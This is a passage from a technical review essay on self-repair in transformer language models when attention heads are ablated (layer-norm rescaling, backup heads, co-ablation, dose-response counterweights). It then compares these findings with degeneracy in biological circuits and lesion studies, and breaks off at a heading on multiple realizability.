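Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it removes that contribution, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the correct token's score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has replaced 60 percent of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. For each head, they looked at the 2 percent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model made up for hardly any of the loss, and sometimes it overcompensated, so that the correct token scored higher without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

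One cause they identified involves no later head or neuron. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, layer normalization divides it by a number proportional to its overall size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head with nothing downstream of it

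$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a correct token has a score of 10, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without rescaling the change would be −0.5, so a 2 percent change in the divisor produces 0.19 logits of "self-repair". Across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation distorts the divisor most. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's score even when the head's direct effect was positive.

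The other cause is that some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes. When the head is removed, they have less to cancel, so they cancel less. McGrath and colleagues saw this in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. A few neurons can account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest neuron made up for at least 10 percent of a head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. But the repair is far from consistent across inputs, at least at the level of individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens where repair was greatest.

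### The same measurement from two mechanisms

The formula can't distinguish a component that takes over from one that stops cancelling. In this invented example, an early head adds 1 to the correct token's score:

| | Later component, head present | Later component, head removed | Final score, before → after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 → 0 | 0.7 |
| Taking over | 0 | +0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 0.7 |

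In both rows, ablating the head lowers the score by 0.3, even though the head's direct effect is 1. But only the bottom row contains another way to produce the answer. In the top row, the head's net effect on the output was never more than 0.3, so the ablation measures it accurately. Self-repair is evidence of an alternative route only if researchers can rule out the case in the top row.

### Which heads gain importance?

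Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to find components that take over. An ordinary importance score can miss them completely. Suppose a model's output depends on a main component q and a backup b:

$$\text{output} = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

With both components set to 1, the output is 1. Removing b changes nothing, so an importance score based on the intact model can't tell it apart from a useless component. Once q is 0, however, the output depends entirely on b. (The two-path toy network behaves in a similar way on familiar inputs.)

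Their method therefore ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads:

score = effect of ablating the head with the main heads gone − effect of ablating it with them present

The "effect" is the size of the change in the model's whole output distribution. A head with the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is.

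On the name-completion task, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by co-ablation score. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.941). The best standard importance score computed on the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring each head's effect only after the removal reached 0.758. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model tracks that of the name movers did almost as well as co-ablation, at 0.93, but removing the heads it selected matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the first eight heads in the co-ablation ranking. Some of the other four heads in that top eight may also take part in the repair, since the documented list isn't necessarily complete.

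Recovering the backup heads depends on which circuit the researcher removes, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall effect on the output. Removing these sets recovered the backups with an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because holding the normalization divisors fixed raised the AUC for removing the name movers to 0.983.

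They also tested whether the selected heads cause the repair. With the name movers removed, they held the top eight heads at their normal outputs so that these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared their score with each head's measured contribution to repair in 12 tests, covering four types of primary head and three prompt formats. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the tests but averaged only 0.12 across all 12. The method recovers a known set of backups well, but so far it is a poor predictor of how much each head repairs in general.

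### Every ablation is a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair reflects a relationship that exists before the ablation. On their account, a later component always responds to the strength of an earlier signal. An ablation changes that signal, the later component responds as usual, and researchers mistake this for a special response to damage.

To test this, they varied the strength of the signal instead of simply deleting it. Their main task was to judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. If an earlier component has one activation on a statement and another on its partner, let m be the midpoint between them and Δ the partner's value minus the statement's own. Setting the component to a value v then amounts to a dose of

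$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 is the normal value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint, where the component no longer favours either answer.

Standard ablations don't control the dose, which depends on the activations in the data. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m = 2, Δ = −2, and setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which is stronger than swapping in the value for the opposite answer. If the activations are 3 and −1, zero ablation is a dose of only −0.5. Replacing a component with its average has the same problem. When Ahmad and colleagues did this to head 9.6 in GPT-2 small (head 6 of layer 9, one of the name movers), the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40 percent of prompt pairs. Uncontrolled doses might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, though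 nobody has shown this for ordinary text.

In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the true/false answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose to these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. (A unit here is a neuron or a similarly fine-grained direction.) Within the normal range, a straight line described most of them fairly well:

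$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what unit r contributes when the dose is 0, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope of its response to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a *counterweight* because its contribution rises as the signal weakens. They call a unit with a positive slope a *relay*. They found a reliable slope in 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights.

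For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted contribution to the right answer's margin on true statements is −0.332 − 0.727λ, where λ is the dose of the signal. The neuron lowers the margin by 1.06 logits at the normal dose (λ = 1) but by only 0.33 at λ = 0. A researcher who removed the signal would therefore record 0.73 logits of self-repair, even though the neuron still lowers the margin and no backup has switched on. At λ = −1, the neuron raises the margin by 0.40 and looks like a backup.

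The strength of these responses also correlates with the models' weights. Units whose input weights align more closely with the earlier neurons' output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any intervention.

The straight line is an approximation. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others reasonably well, but a gentle curve predicted them better. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other units.

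### Backup or counterweight?

The obvious place to test the two accounts is the name-completion circuit, which both teams studied. If a backup waits until the main heads fail, one might expect it to do nothing until the damage passes some threshold. Gong and colleagues reduced the output of the three name movers in steps and measured how much the margin fell when they then ablated a documented backup:

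| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of ablating one backup (logits) | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The effect grows almost exactly in proportion to the damage, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. But this doesn't rule out a true backup. In the formula q + (1 − q)b, the backup contributes nothing when q is 1, and its contribution also rises linearly as q falls. The linear growth is therefore evidence against an abrupt switch, but it doesn't show what the component does in the intact model.

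That depends on both terms of the equation. A unit's contribution in the intact model is $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$, which can be negative, zero or positive even when the slope is negative. A "counterweight" in the technical sense could therefore be a unit whose contribution is negative and becomes less so after an ablation, one whose contribution goes from zero to positive, or one whose small positive contribution grows. Ahmad and colleagues' slopes for the name-completion heads don't show which of these describes the heads.

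Gong and colleagues' measurements come closer. They added up the direct contributions of three groups of heads to the margin, before and after removing the name movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

As a group, the backup heads already helped a little in the intact model and helped about three times as much after the ablation, so they weren't suppressing heads that had weakened. The co-ablation score also tends to exclude such heads, because ablating a suppressing head has a smaller effect once it suppresses less.

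However, the backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation from attention heads. The other 133 heads had been lowering the right name's margin overall, and they include two that suppress it directly. Weaker suppression probably explains much of their change, although Gong and colleagues don't break it down by head. Ahmad and colleagues found the steepest slope in one of these suppressors, head 10.7, at −0.886, seven times as steep as the next. McDougall and colleagues had previously shown that this head lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict.

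The two studies seem to disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no clear slope there (−0.012, standard error 0.007). Different interventions could explain this. Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero, while Ahmad and colleagues left one active and moved the other two towards their values for a different name.

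After such a swap, the name movers still write *a* name, so a head that responds to the lack of any name might not react. Rushing and Nanda suggest a mechanism of this kind in their "iterative inference" hypothesis, in which several heads can perform the same step and the first to do so signals to the rest that it's done. An ablation would remove that signal, but a swap might preserve it. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and respond only to ablation. They also report that all ten heads they tested showed a reliable slope under another version of their measurement, so the null result for head 10.6 is fragile.

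The most plausible reading is that both processes occur in GPT-2 small and contribute similar amounts. The balance differs in other models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair on the same task into weaker suppression, changes in all other components, and rescaling. When they ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, self-repair came to 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other components 0.51 and rescaling the rest. (The 0.51 is a net figure for everything outside the suppressing heads, so it may include neurons that also eased off.)

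They then compared six Pythia models after removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each. These are the smallest and largest:

| Model | Suppression in the intact model, as share of the margin | Share of the loss offset by weaker suppression | Share of the loss left at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 25% | 73% | None (the margin rose slightly) |
| Pythia-12B | 5% | Just over 10% | 76% |

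The smaller model suppresses the right name heavily to begin with, so it has more suppression to release, and its other heads also compensate more. On this task, ablating the retrieval heads would therefore make them look irrelevant in the smaller model, but would come fairly close to measuring their direct contribution in the larger one.

### What ablation misses

If a backup takes over when a component is removed, ablating that component alone understates what it does and can hide the backup entirely. In Gong and colleagues' tests, the margin started at 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven individual effects.

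Even without all eleven, the model kept about half of its margin and preferred the right name 71 percent of the time. So the name movers do most of the copying when the model is intact, but they aren't strictly necessary, because the ability to complete the sentence depends on a larger set of parts.

Self-repair weakens one objection to scattered mechanisms, since a behaviour that looks localized in an intact model may have other routes available. It doesn't show that those routes generalize, because a computation that survives ablation can still be rote. McGrath and colleagues used prompts that require stored facts, such as Honus Wagner's sport, and the later layers still restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

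### Does the backup follow the same rule?

Some evidence suggests that the backup heads in the name-completion circuit can respond to the same cue as the name movers. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text without ablation. They also started copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Gong and colleagues found that, on average, the documented backup heads attend to the indirect object 5.8 times as much as other heads do.

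But a head can attend to the right name on these sentences for more than one reason, and Wang and colleagues had already found that only half of the backups closely resemble name movers. The backups also duplicate only the last step of the procedure, which is copying the name. They depend on the same earlier heads as the name movers to determine *which* name to copy. If that earlier step uses a heuristic, the backups will rely on it too.

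None of these papers tests whether the backups give the right answers on inputs that differ systematically from the ones used to find them. Gong and colleagues came closest by trying two other sentence templates, such as "While … were at the …, … passed a … to". Their method recovered the same backups almost as well, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92. This shows that the same heads gain importance in similar sentences, but it is little evidence of how far the heads' rule extends.

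An experiment to test this would identify the backups on familiar sentences and then keep the list fixed. It would compare four versions of the model (intact, without the name movers, without the backups, and without either) on three kinds of input:

- new sentences from the familiar templates
- sentences that make *copying* harder, for example by using invented names
- sentences that make *choosing* harder, such as the passages in which both names occur twice

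The important comparison is how much more the removal of the name movers hurts on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. With invented accuracies, the result might look like this:

| Model | Familiar sentences | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 99% | 90% |
| Name movers removed, if the backups copy any name | 96% | 87% |
| Name movers removed, if the backups copy only common names | 96% | 55% |

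Familiar sentences can't distinguish the last two rows. On invented names, the ablation costs 3 points in one case and 35 in the other.

The version without the backups also matters, because the backups might contribute more on unfamiliar inputs even when the name movers are present. In the third set of sentences, the name movers and the backups might both fail because they depend on the same earlier step, so equal failure there would not show that they copy names in the same way.

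Accuracy alone could mislead, since a weakened model may make more mistakes on hard inputs even if it follows the same rule. Researchers should also record the margin and compare the results with those for other heads whose removal does equal damage on familiar sentences. They should repeat the test at several ablation strengths and with the normalization divisors fixed, so that they don't mistake a side effect of the ablation for a failure of the backup. They should also check whether the backups make the same mistakes as the name movers, because a model can regain a behaviour by another method.

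If the backup heads copied invented names as well as the name movers do, the model would have two sets of heads that can perform a general copying step, and would need only one of them. If they failed, the model's ability to copy unfamiliar names would depend on the three name movers, even though removing them barely affects familiar sentences.

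## What has neuroscience learned from degenerate circuits?

Biologists knew that removing a part can change surprisingly little long before researchers began ablating attention heads. They explain many such cases by degeneracy, and their research on it addresses whether two mechanisms that behave alike under ordinary conditions also do so under unusual ones, a question the work on self-repair leaves open.

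### From the genetic code to the brain

*Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) argues that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to nervous systems.

The genetic code is the simplest case of degeneracy. Cells read RNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and there are 64 codons but only 20 amino acids. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) points out that UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all stand for the amino acid serine, so a mutation in the last letter of any of them leaves the protein unchanged. Similarly, antibodies with different structures can bind the same target, and different groups of neurons in the brain can produce the same movement.

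Rathour and Narayanan (2019), in *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, quote Edelman and Gally's definition of degeneracy, which includes the qualification that different elements "may yield the same or different functions depending on the context". This matters a good deal for generalization because different structures, unlike identical copies, may perform the same function only in some conditions.

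This is true even of codons. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) cites an experiment in which Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel (2013) cut off bacteria's supply of an amino acid. Some of that amino acid's codons then produced protein up to 100 times faster than others, so the codons were no longer interchangeable even though they still encoded the same amino acid.

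A common test for degeneracy is to delete a gene and see whether the animal copes. Rathour and Narayanan warn that a deficit doesn't rule out degeneracy, because the animal adapts to the missing gene and the adaptation may cause the deficit. The result also depends on which function the experimenter measures. For example, some neurons in the hippocampus respond most strongly to inputs at a particular frequency, a property called resonance. Several types of ion channel can produce resonance, and a neuron with two of these types stops resonating only when both are gone. Either type will therefore seem dispensable if the experimenter checks only whether the neuron resonates, but may not if they measure exactly how it resonates.

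### Putting a number on degeneracy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of Degeneracy and Redundancy in Biological Networks*, proposed a way to measure both properties. An experimenter adds random noise to part of a system and calculates how much information the output then carries about that part. This quantity is the mutual information:

$$MI(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(A,O) is the entropy of A and O taken together. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, give the formula for redundancy as

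$$R(X;O) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j^1;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

and Kocaoglu and Alexander write degeneracy as

$$D(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O)\rangle - \frac{k}{n}MI^P(X;O)\right]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- X is a system of n elements, and O is its output.
- $X_j^k$ is the j-th subset that contains k elements, so $X_j^1$ is a single element.
- $MI^P$ is the mutual information when the experimenter perturbs that subset with noise.
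- The angle brackets stand for the average over all subsets of size k.

Redundancy is therefore the sum of the elements' individual influences minus the influence of the whole system. Degeneracy compares the average influence of subsets of each size k with k/n of the whole system's influence, where n is the number of elements in the system.

A small example has four light switches, each of which reverses the state of every lamp it controls, like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase. The experimenter flips some of them at random, leaves the rest alone, and looks at the lamps. In the mixed wiring, one switch controls only lamp A, another controls only lamp B, and the other two each control both.

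| Wiring | 1 switch perturbed | 2 switches | 3 switches | 4 switches | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lamps, one switch each | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0 | 0 |
| One lamp, all four switches | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two lamps, mixed wiring | 1 bit | 1.83 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 | 1.83 |

The 1.83 bits in the last row is an average over the six pairs of switches. Five pairs can set the lamps independently, which gives 2 bits, but the two identical switches can only change both lamps together, which gives 1 bit. Redundancy is 4 × 1 − 2 = 2, and degeneracy is

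$$(1 - 0.5) + (1.83 - 1) + (2 - 1.5) + (2 - 2) = 1.83$$

Degeneracy is highest in the mixed wiring, where the switches overlap in what they control but aren't all copies of each other. It is only slightly higher than with the single lamp, but Tononi and colleagues found a clearer contrast in simulated neural networks. Degeneracy was low when each element affected the output independently or when many affected it in the same way, and high when elements had both overlapping and independent effects.

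The measure has practical problems. When Kocaoglu and Alexander applied it to random networks of ten on/off nodes, cutting connections seemed to increase degeneracy, because the isolated nodes had stopped changing and the measure couldn't distinguish them from robust ones. After they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered average degeneracy, as expected. Some individual networks still had negative values for particular subset sizes, and negative values have no clear biological meaning.

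The redundancy score also becomes impossible to calculate as networks grow. A network of 100 on/off nodes has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a simulation would have to visit each of them at least once. Albert and colleagues note that the score also doesn't identify which elements are redundant. For a language model, ablating selected heads together and separately is more practical and more informative.

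Even a perfect calculation would provide little evidence about generalization, because the formulas measure how much the elements influence the output, not whether the output is correct. Swapping the labels on the two lamps, for example, would not change any number in the table.

(The terms also vary between papers. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) defines degeneracy as the entropy of a system's beliefs about the causes of its sensations, and redundancy as the complexity cost of forming those beliefs.)

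### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The classic study of degenerate circuits concerns the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. A small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives the muscles of the pylorus, at the back of the stomach. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a circuit in which one pacemaker neuron and two pyloric dilator neurons fire together, followed by one lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, then five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. Researchers can identify the same types of neuron in every animal, so they can compare individuals part by part.

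Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, asked how precisely an animal has to tune such a circuit. They reduced it to three model cells, one for each group, and prepared five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of the LP cell and six of the PY cell. They connected the cells through seven synapses, each with one of five or six possible strengths, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

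About a fifth of the circuits produced something like the pyloric rhythm. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as its period and the length of each cell's burst, with recordings from real lobsters. About 450,000 circuits, or 2.2 percent of all the circuits, were within the lobsters' range on every feature.

These circuits differed widely in their synapses and cells. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reproduces two that generate the same firing pattern with completely different ion channel and synapse properties. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) also found variation in real animals, with three potassium currents in LP neurons differing two- to fourfold between crabs.

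About 98 percent of the circuits did not meet the criteria, however, so the parameters still matter even though 450,000 circuits worked. A cell or synapse that works in one circuit may be useless in another, because its effect depends on the other cells and synapses.

Within each animal, the pyloric circuit is both localized and consistent, because it has only about a dozen neurons and they do the same job cycle after cycle. The implementation varies between animals. The closest parallel is with separately trained networks, such as the clock and pizza networks, which add equally well by different means. Neither case shows that a computation can be scattered within one animal or network and still generalize, so neither counts against the requirement claim.

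### Matching circuits under heat

The simulations compared circuits under normal conditions, and later experiments tested whether real circuits still match under stress. Temperature is a demanding test because it affects every ion channel and synapse, but to different degrees.

In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks. They then removed the cluster of neurons that contains the pyloric circuit and warmed it. Between 11 and 23°C, the circuits from all three groups behaved alike. The rhythm sped up with temperature, but each neuron kept firing at the same point in the cycle.

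Above 23°C the circuits began to differ. Those from cold-acclimated crabs produced less regular rhythms, and the relative timing of the neurons varied more from animal to animal. At higher temperatures the rhythm stopped, though it returned when the researchers cooled the circuit. Tang and colleagues concluded that heat had exposed individual differences that were invisible at moderate temperatures.

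A circuit's tolerance of heat also depends on the chemical signals it receives. In *Circuit Robustness to Temperature Perturbation Is Altered by Neuromodulators*, Haddad and Marder (2018) cut off the signals that normally reach the circuit from elsewhere in the nervous system, and heat then disrupted its rhythm more easily. Adding proctolin, a natural signalling molecule, made the rhythm more robust, while serotonin made it less so. Again, animals differed considerably in how their rhythms broke down.

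Models help to explain why. Alonso and Marder (2019) examined six model neurons that fire in similar bursts but differ by as much as threefold in the density of their ion channels. Gradually weakening one of the currents affected the neurons quite differently. In *Temperature Compensation in a Small Rhythmic Circuit* (2020), the same researchers built several models of the whole pyloric circuit that kept their rhythm over a range of temperatures. As the temperature rose, the relative importance of the currents driving the rhythm changed, and deleting a current could have different effects when the circuit was warm than when it was cold.

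This is the pyloric result most relevant to the requirement claim, because it shows a single circuit that keeps performing its function while its mechanism changes with the conditions. A defender of the claim could correctly reply that the same few neurons are active throughout. The mechanism is consistent at the level of neurons but not of currents, so here too the answer depends on the level at which the mechanism is described.

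The temperature experiments also show that different implementations can keep working over a fairly wide range of temperatures. But crabs experience large daily and seasonal temperature changes in the ocean, so natural selection has presumably removed most of the circuits that fail within that range. It has had much less influence on how circuits behave outside it.

The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained show a similar pattern. They performed alike on ordinary sentences but not on rearranged ones. In both crabs and neural networks, equal performance under familiar conditions seems to be weak evidence of equal performance elsewhere.

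The analogy is loose, though, because heat changes the circuit itself, while an unfamiliar sentence leaves a model's weights unchanged. Adding noise to all the weights would be closer to heating a crab's neurons. A network might tolerate such noise and still fail on new sentences, or the reverse.

### Why lesions and scans can miss a mechanism

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes a straightforward plan researchers once had for finding where the human brain performs a function. They hoped that studies of patients with brain damage would show which areas were necessary for a task, and that scans of healthy people would show which were sufficient.

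*Degeneracy and Cognitive Anatomy* (Price and Friston, 2002) explains why degeneracy undermines this plan. If either of two sets of areas can support a task, lesion studies will suggest that neither is necessary, just as single ablations did in the two-path toy network. If healthy people use both, a scan shows activity in both but not that either would be enough alone. Genon and colleagues quote the resulting worry that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any behavioural function.

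As with ablations, the remedy is to look at combinations of lesions. Seghier and Price (2018), in *Interpreting and Utilising Intersubject Variability in Brain Function*, cite evidence that damage to two reading pathways impairs reading more than damage to one. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* notes that degeneracy can explain why several lesions together may do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small when they removed the name movers and their backups.

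People sometimes use different brain areas to do the same task. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (de Wit and Matheson, 2022) describes a study in which native speakers of Chinese and of English did simple arithmetic. Both groups saw the same Arabic numerals and performed equally well, but one group relied more on areas around the left Sylvian fissure, which are usually associated with language, and the other relied more on a network of visual and premotor areas. Seghier and Price report that language depends mainly on the right hemisphere, instead of the left, in about 7 percent of people.

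Differences like these can make group averages misleading. In Seghier and Price's example, people see a number, such as 8, and have to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 8. One person might add them one at a time, while another might calculate 8 × 9 ÷ 2. Both get 36, but they probably use different brain areas. Averaging their scans would hide activity that only one person shows and could suggest a combination of areas that neither uses.

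The two methods also scale differently. Adding one number at a time works for 800 in principle, but most people would make a mistake. The formula takes about as many steps as before. A scan that showed different activity in the two people would not show which of them used the method that scales better.

The same brain can also acquire a new way to do a task. In a study that de Wit and Matheson describe, sighted people wore blindfolds during five days of intensive braille training. By disrupting their visual cortex with magnetic pulses, the researchers showed that it had become causally involved in touch by the end of the training.

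### Two ways to read a word

Reading aloud is probably the most useful example for questions about generalization, because researchers know how its two strategies differ on unfamiliar inputs. Seghier and Price describe one strategy as applying rules that link spelling to sound, and the other as recognizing whole words. People differ in how much they use each, partly because of how they learned to read.

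On most familiar words, both strategies give the same pronunciation. Other words separate them:

| Word | Spelling-to-sound rules | Whole-word recognition |
|---|---|---|
| "mint" (regular) | Correct | Correct |
| "pint" (irregular) | Wrong, rhymes with "mint" | Correct |
| "blint" (invented) | Correct | No stored pronunciation |

This closely resembles the toy network that doubles numbers by calculating on one path and looking up the answer on another. Someone who can read "mint" after a brain injury might have either route left. Only the rules help much with "blint", so a test of only regular words could not show whether the person could still read new ones.

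Neuropsychologists have found patients with each pattern of damage. In surface dyslexia, people can read regular and invented words but tend to pronounce irregular ones as if they followed the rules. In phonological dyslexia, people read familiar words fairly well, including irregular ones, but struggle with invented ones. Such a pair of opposite patterns is called a *double dissociation*. Either pattern alone could arise just because one kind of word is harder to read, but difficulty can't easily explain both.

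Double dissociations are some of the best evidence that a brain has partly separate mechanisms for two abilities, but they aren't conclusive. Plaut (1995) showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* that damage to a trained neural network could produce a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although no part of the network specialized in either kind.

In the reading example, people need spelling-to-sound rules to read new words, but someone who used only those rules would mispronounce "pint". Good readers of English therefore need both a general procedure and memorized exceptions. When a task has exceptions, finding a second mechanism that stores answers is not evidence that the first one fails to generalize.

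### Evidence for stable specialization

Brain functions can still have stable locations. Language depends mainly on the right hemisphere in about 7 percent of people, but mainly on the left in most of the rest. De Wit and Matheson, who are critical of brain mapping, accept that damage to early visual areas causes predictable blind regions in a person's field of view, and that magnetic stimulation of the cortex has predictable effects on behaviour.

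Particular brain areas also recur across individuals. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) found a region in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to objects in 12 of the 15 people they tested. Its location was similar enough between people for other laboratories to find it again.

Some brain damage has severe and lasting effects. Surgery removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of the patient H.M.'s brain, and he could hardly form new memories afterwards. Genon and colleagues describe this case as the basis for inferring that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. If another part of his brain could have taken over, the surgery would not have been so harmful.

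But locating a deficit is not the same as locating a function. *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* (Frisch, 2014) traces this objection to Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who treated soldiers with brain injuries in the First World War. Goldstein observed that the same symptom can arise in different ways and that patients may be able to say a word in conversation but not in a test. Even when an area is well located, it can be hard to say what it does. Genon and colleagues list over 20 functions that researchers have attributed to the hippocampus, including spatial navigation, detecting novelty and creative thinking.

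Part of the explanation is that the brain uses the same areas for several purposes. According to de Wit and Matheson, dividing the brain more finely may reduce this overlap but doesn't eliminate it. Even single neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* can take part in sensing or movement, depending on the context. In the language models Li and Subramani studied, by contrast, the circuits for different tasks were much more distinct at the finer grain.

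Recent reviews treat degeneracy as normal. Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, collect examples from bacteria to human cognition. Ozkirli and colleagues consider degeneracy one of several possible reasons so many reported links between brain and behaviour fail to replicate. For instance, one study linked political orientation to grey matter volume in two brain areas, but an attempt to replicate this and several similar findings failed almost completely.

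However, failed replications are weak evidence of degeneracy. If different brains support the same behaviour in different ways, links between one area and that behaviour should be hard to replicate, but small samples and poorly defined categories would have the same effect. The arithmetic and reading studies are better evidence because they identify the different ways brains perform each task.

Ozkirli and colleagues also argue that some functions may have no local mechanism. They imagine an animal with 60 on/off neurons that always lifts its right limb when it sees red and its left when it sees green. The pattern across all 60 neurons determines the movement, but no one could predict the movement from any smaller group. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows that an animal could in principle follow a rule perfectly without a localized mechanism.

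### Where the comparison with networks breaks down

The experimental lessons apply fairly directly to trained networks because they depend on the logic of the tests. For instance, averaging over models that work differently could produce a mechanism that none of them has.

The *reasons* for degeneracy are less likely to apply to language models. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. Animals that keep functioning despite injuries, mutations and accidents of development are more likely to leave offspring. A deployed language model is normally intact, and training rewards the right output from the whole network, so it does not reinforce a head that would be useful only if another head were removed.

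Dropout is the closest thing to injury in ordinary training. It could favour backups for much the same reason that injuries do in animals, although the Hydra effect also occurs without dropout. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) suggests building degeneracy into engineered systems to make them more robust and adaptable, which would be a deliberate substitute for evolutionary pressure.

Brains also change after damage. Frisch describes slow-growing tumours that reach several centimetres before they cause noticeable cognitive problems, apparently because functions gradually shift to other areas. A patient who has recovered may therefore be using a mechanism that didn't exist before the injury. De Wit and Matheson point out that if functions do shift this way, the areas that take them on should get worse at their old jobs, but such losses are rarely reported.

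A language model with fixed weights can't learn a replacement in this way, so whatever compensates for an ablated head was already in the network. Ablation is therefore better evidence about an intact network than recovery is about an intact brain.

Researchers also have much more control over networks than over patients. They can't choose where a stroke occurs, and they rarely have a full record of the patient's abilities beforehand. With a model, they can remove either mechanism or both, restore them exactly, and repeat the test on any number of unfamiliar inputs. They could run the equivalent of the "mint", "pint" and "blint" test on the same network with each route removed in turn.

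## What does multiple realizability imply for the inference?

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different physical or computational structures can implement the same function or mental state. It counts against the requirement claim, though less directly than it first appears. It also led the philosopher Jaegwon Kim to an argument that gives one of the better reasons to care whether a model uses the same mechanism on every input.

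### Pain, octopuses and money

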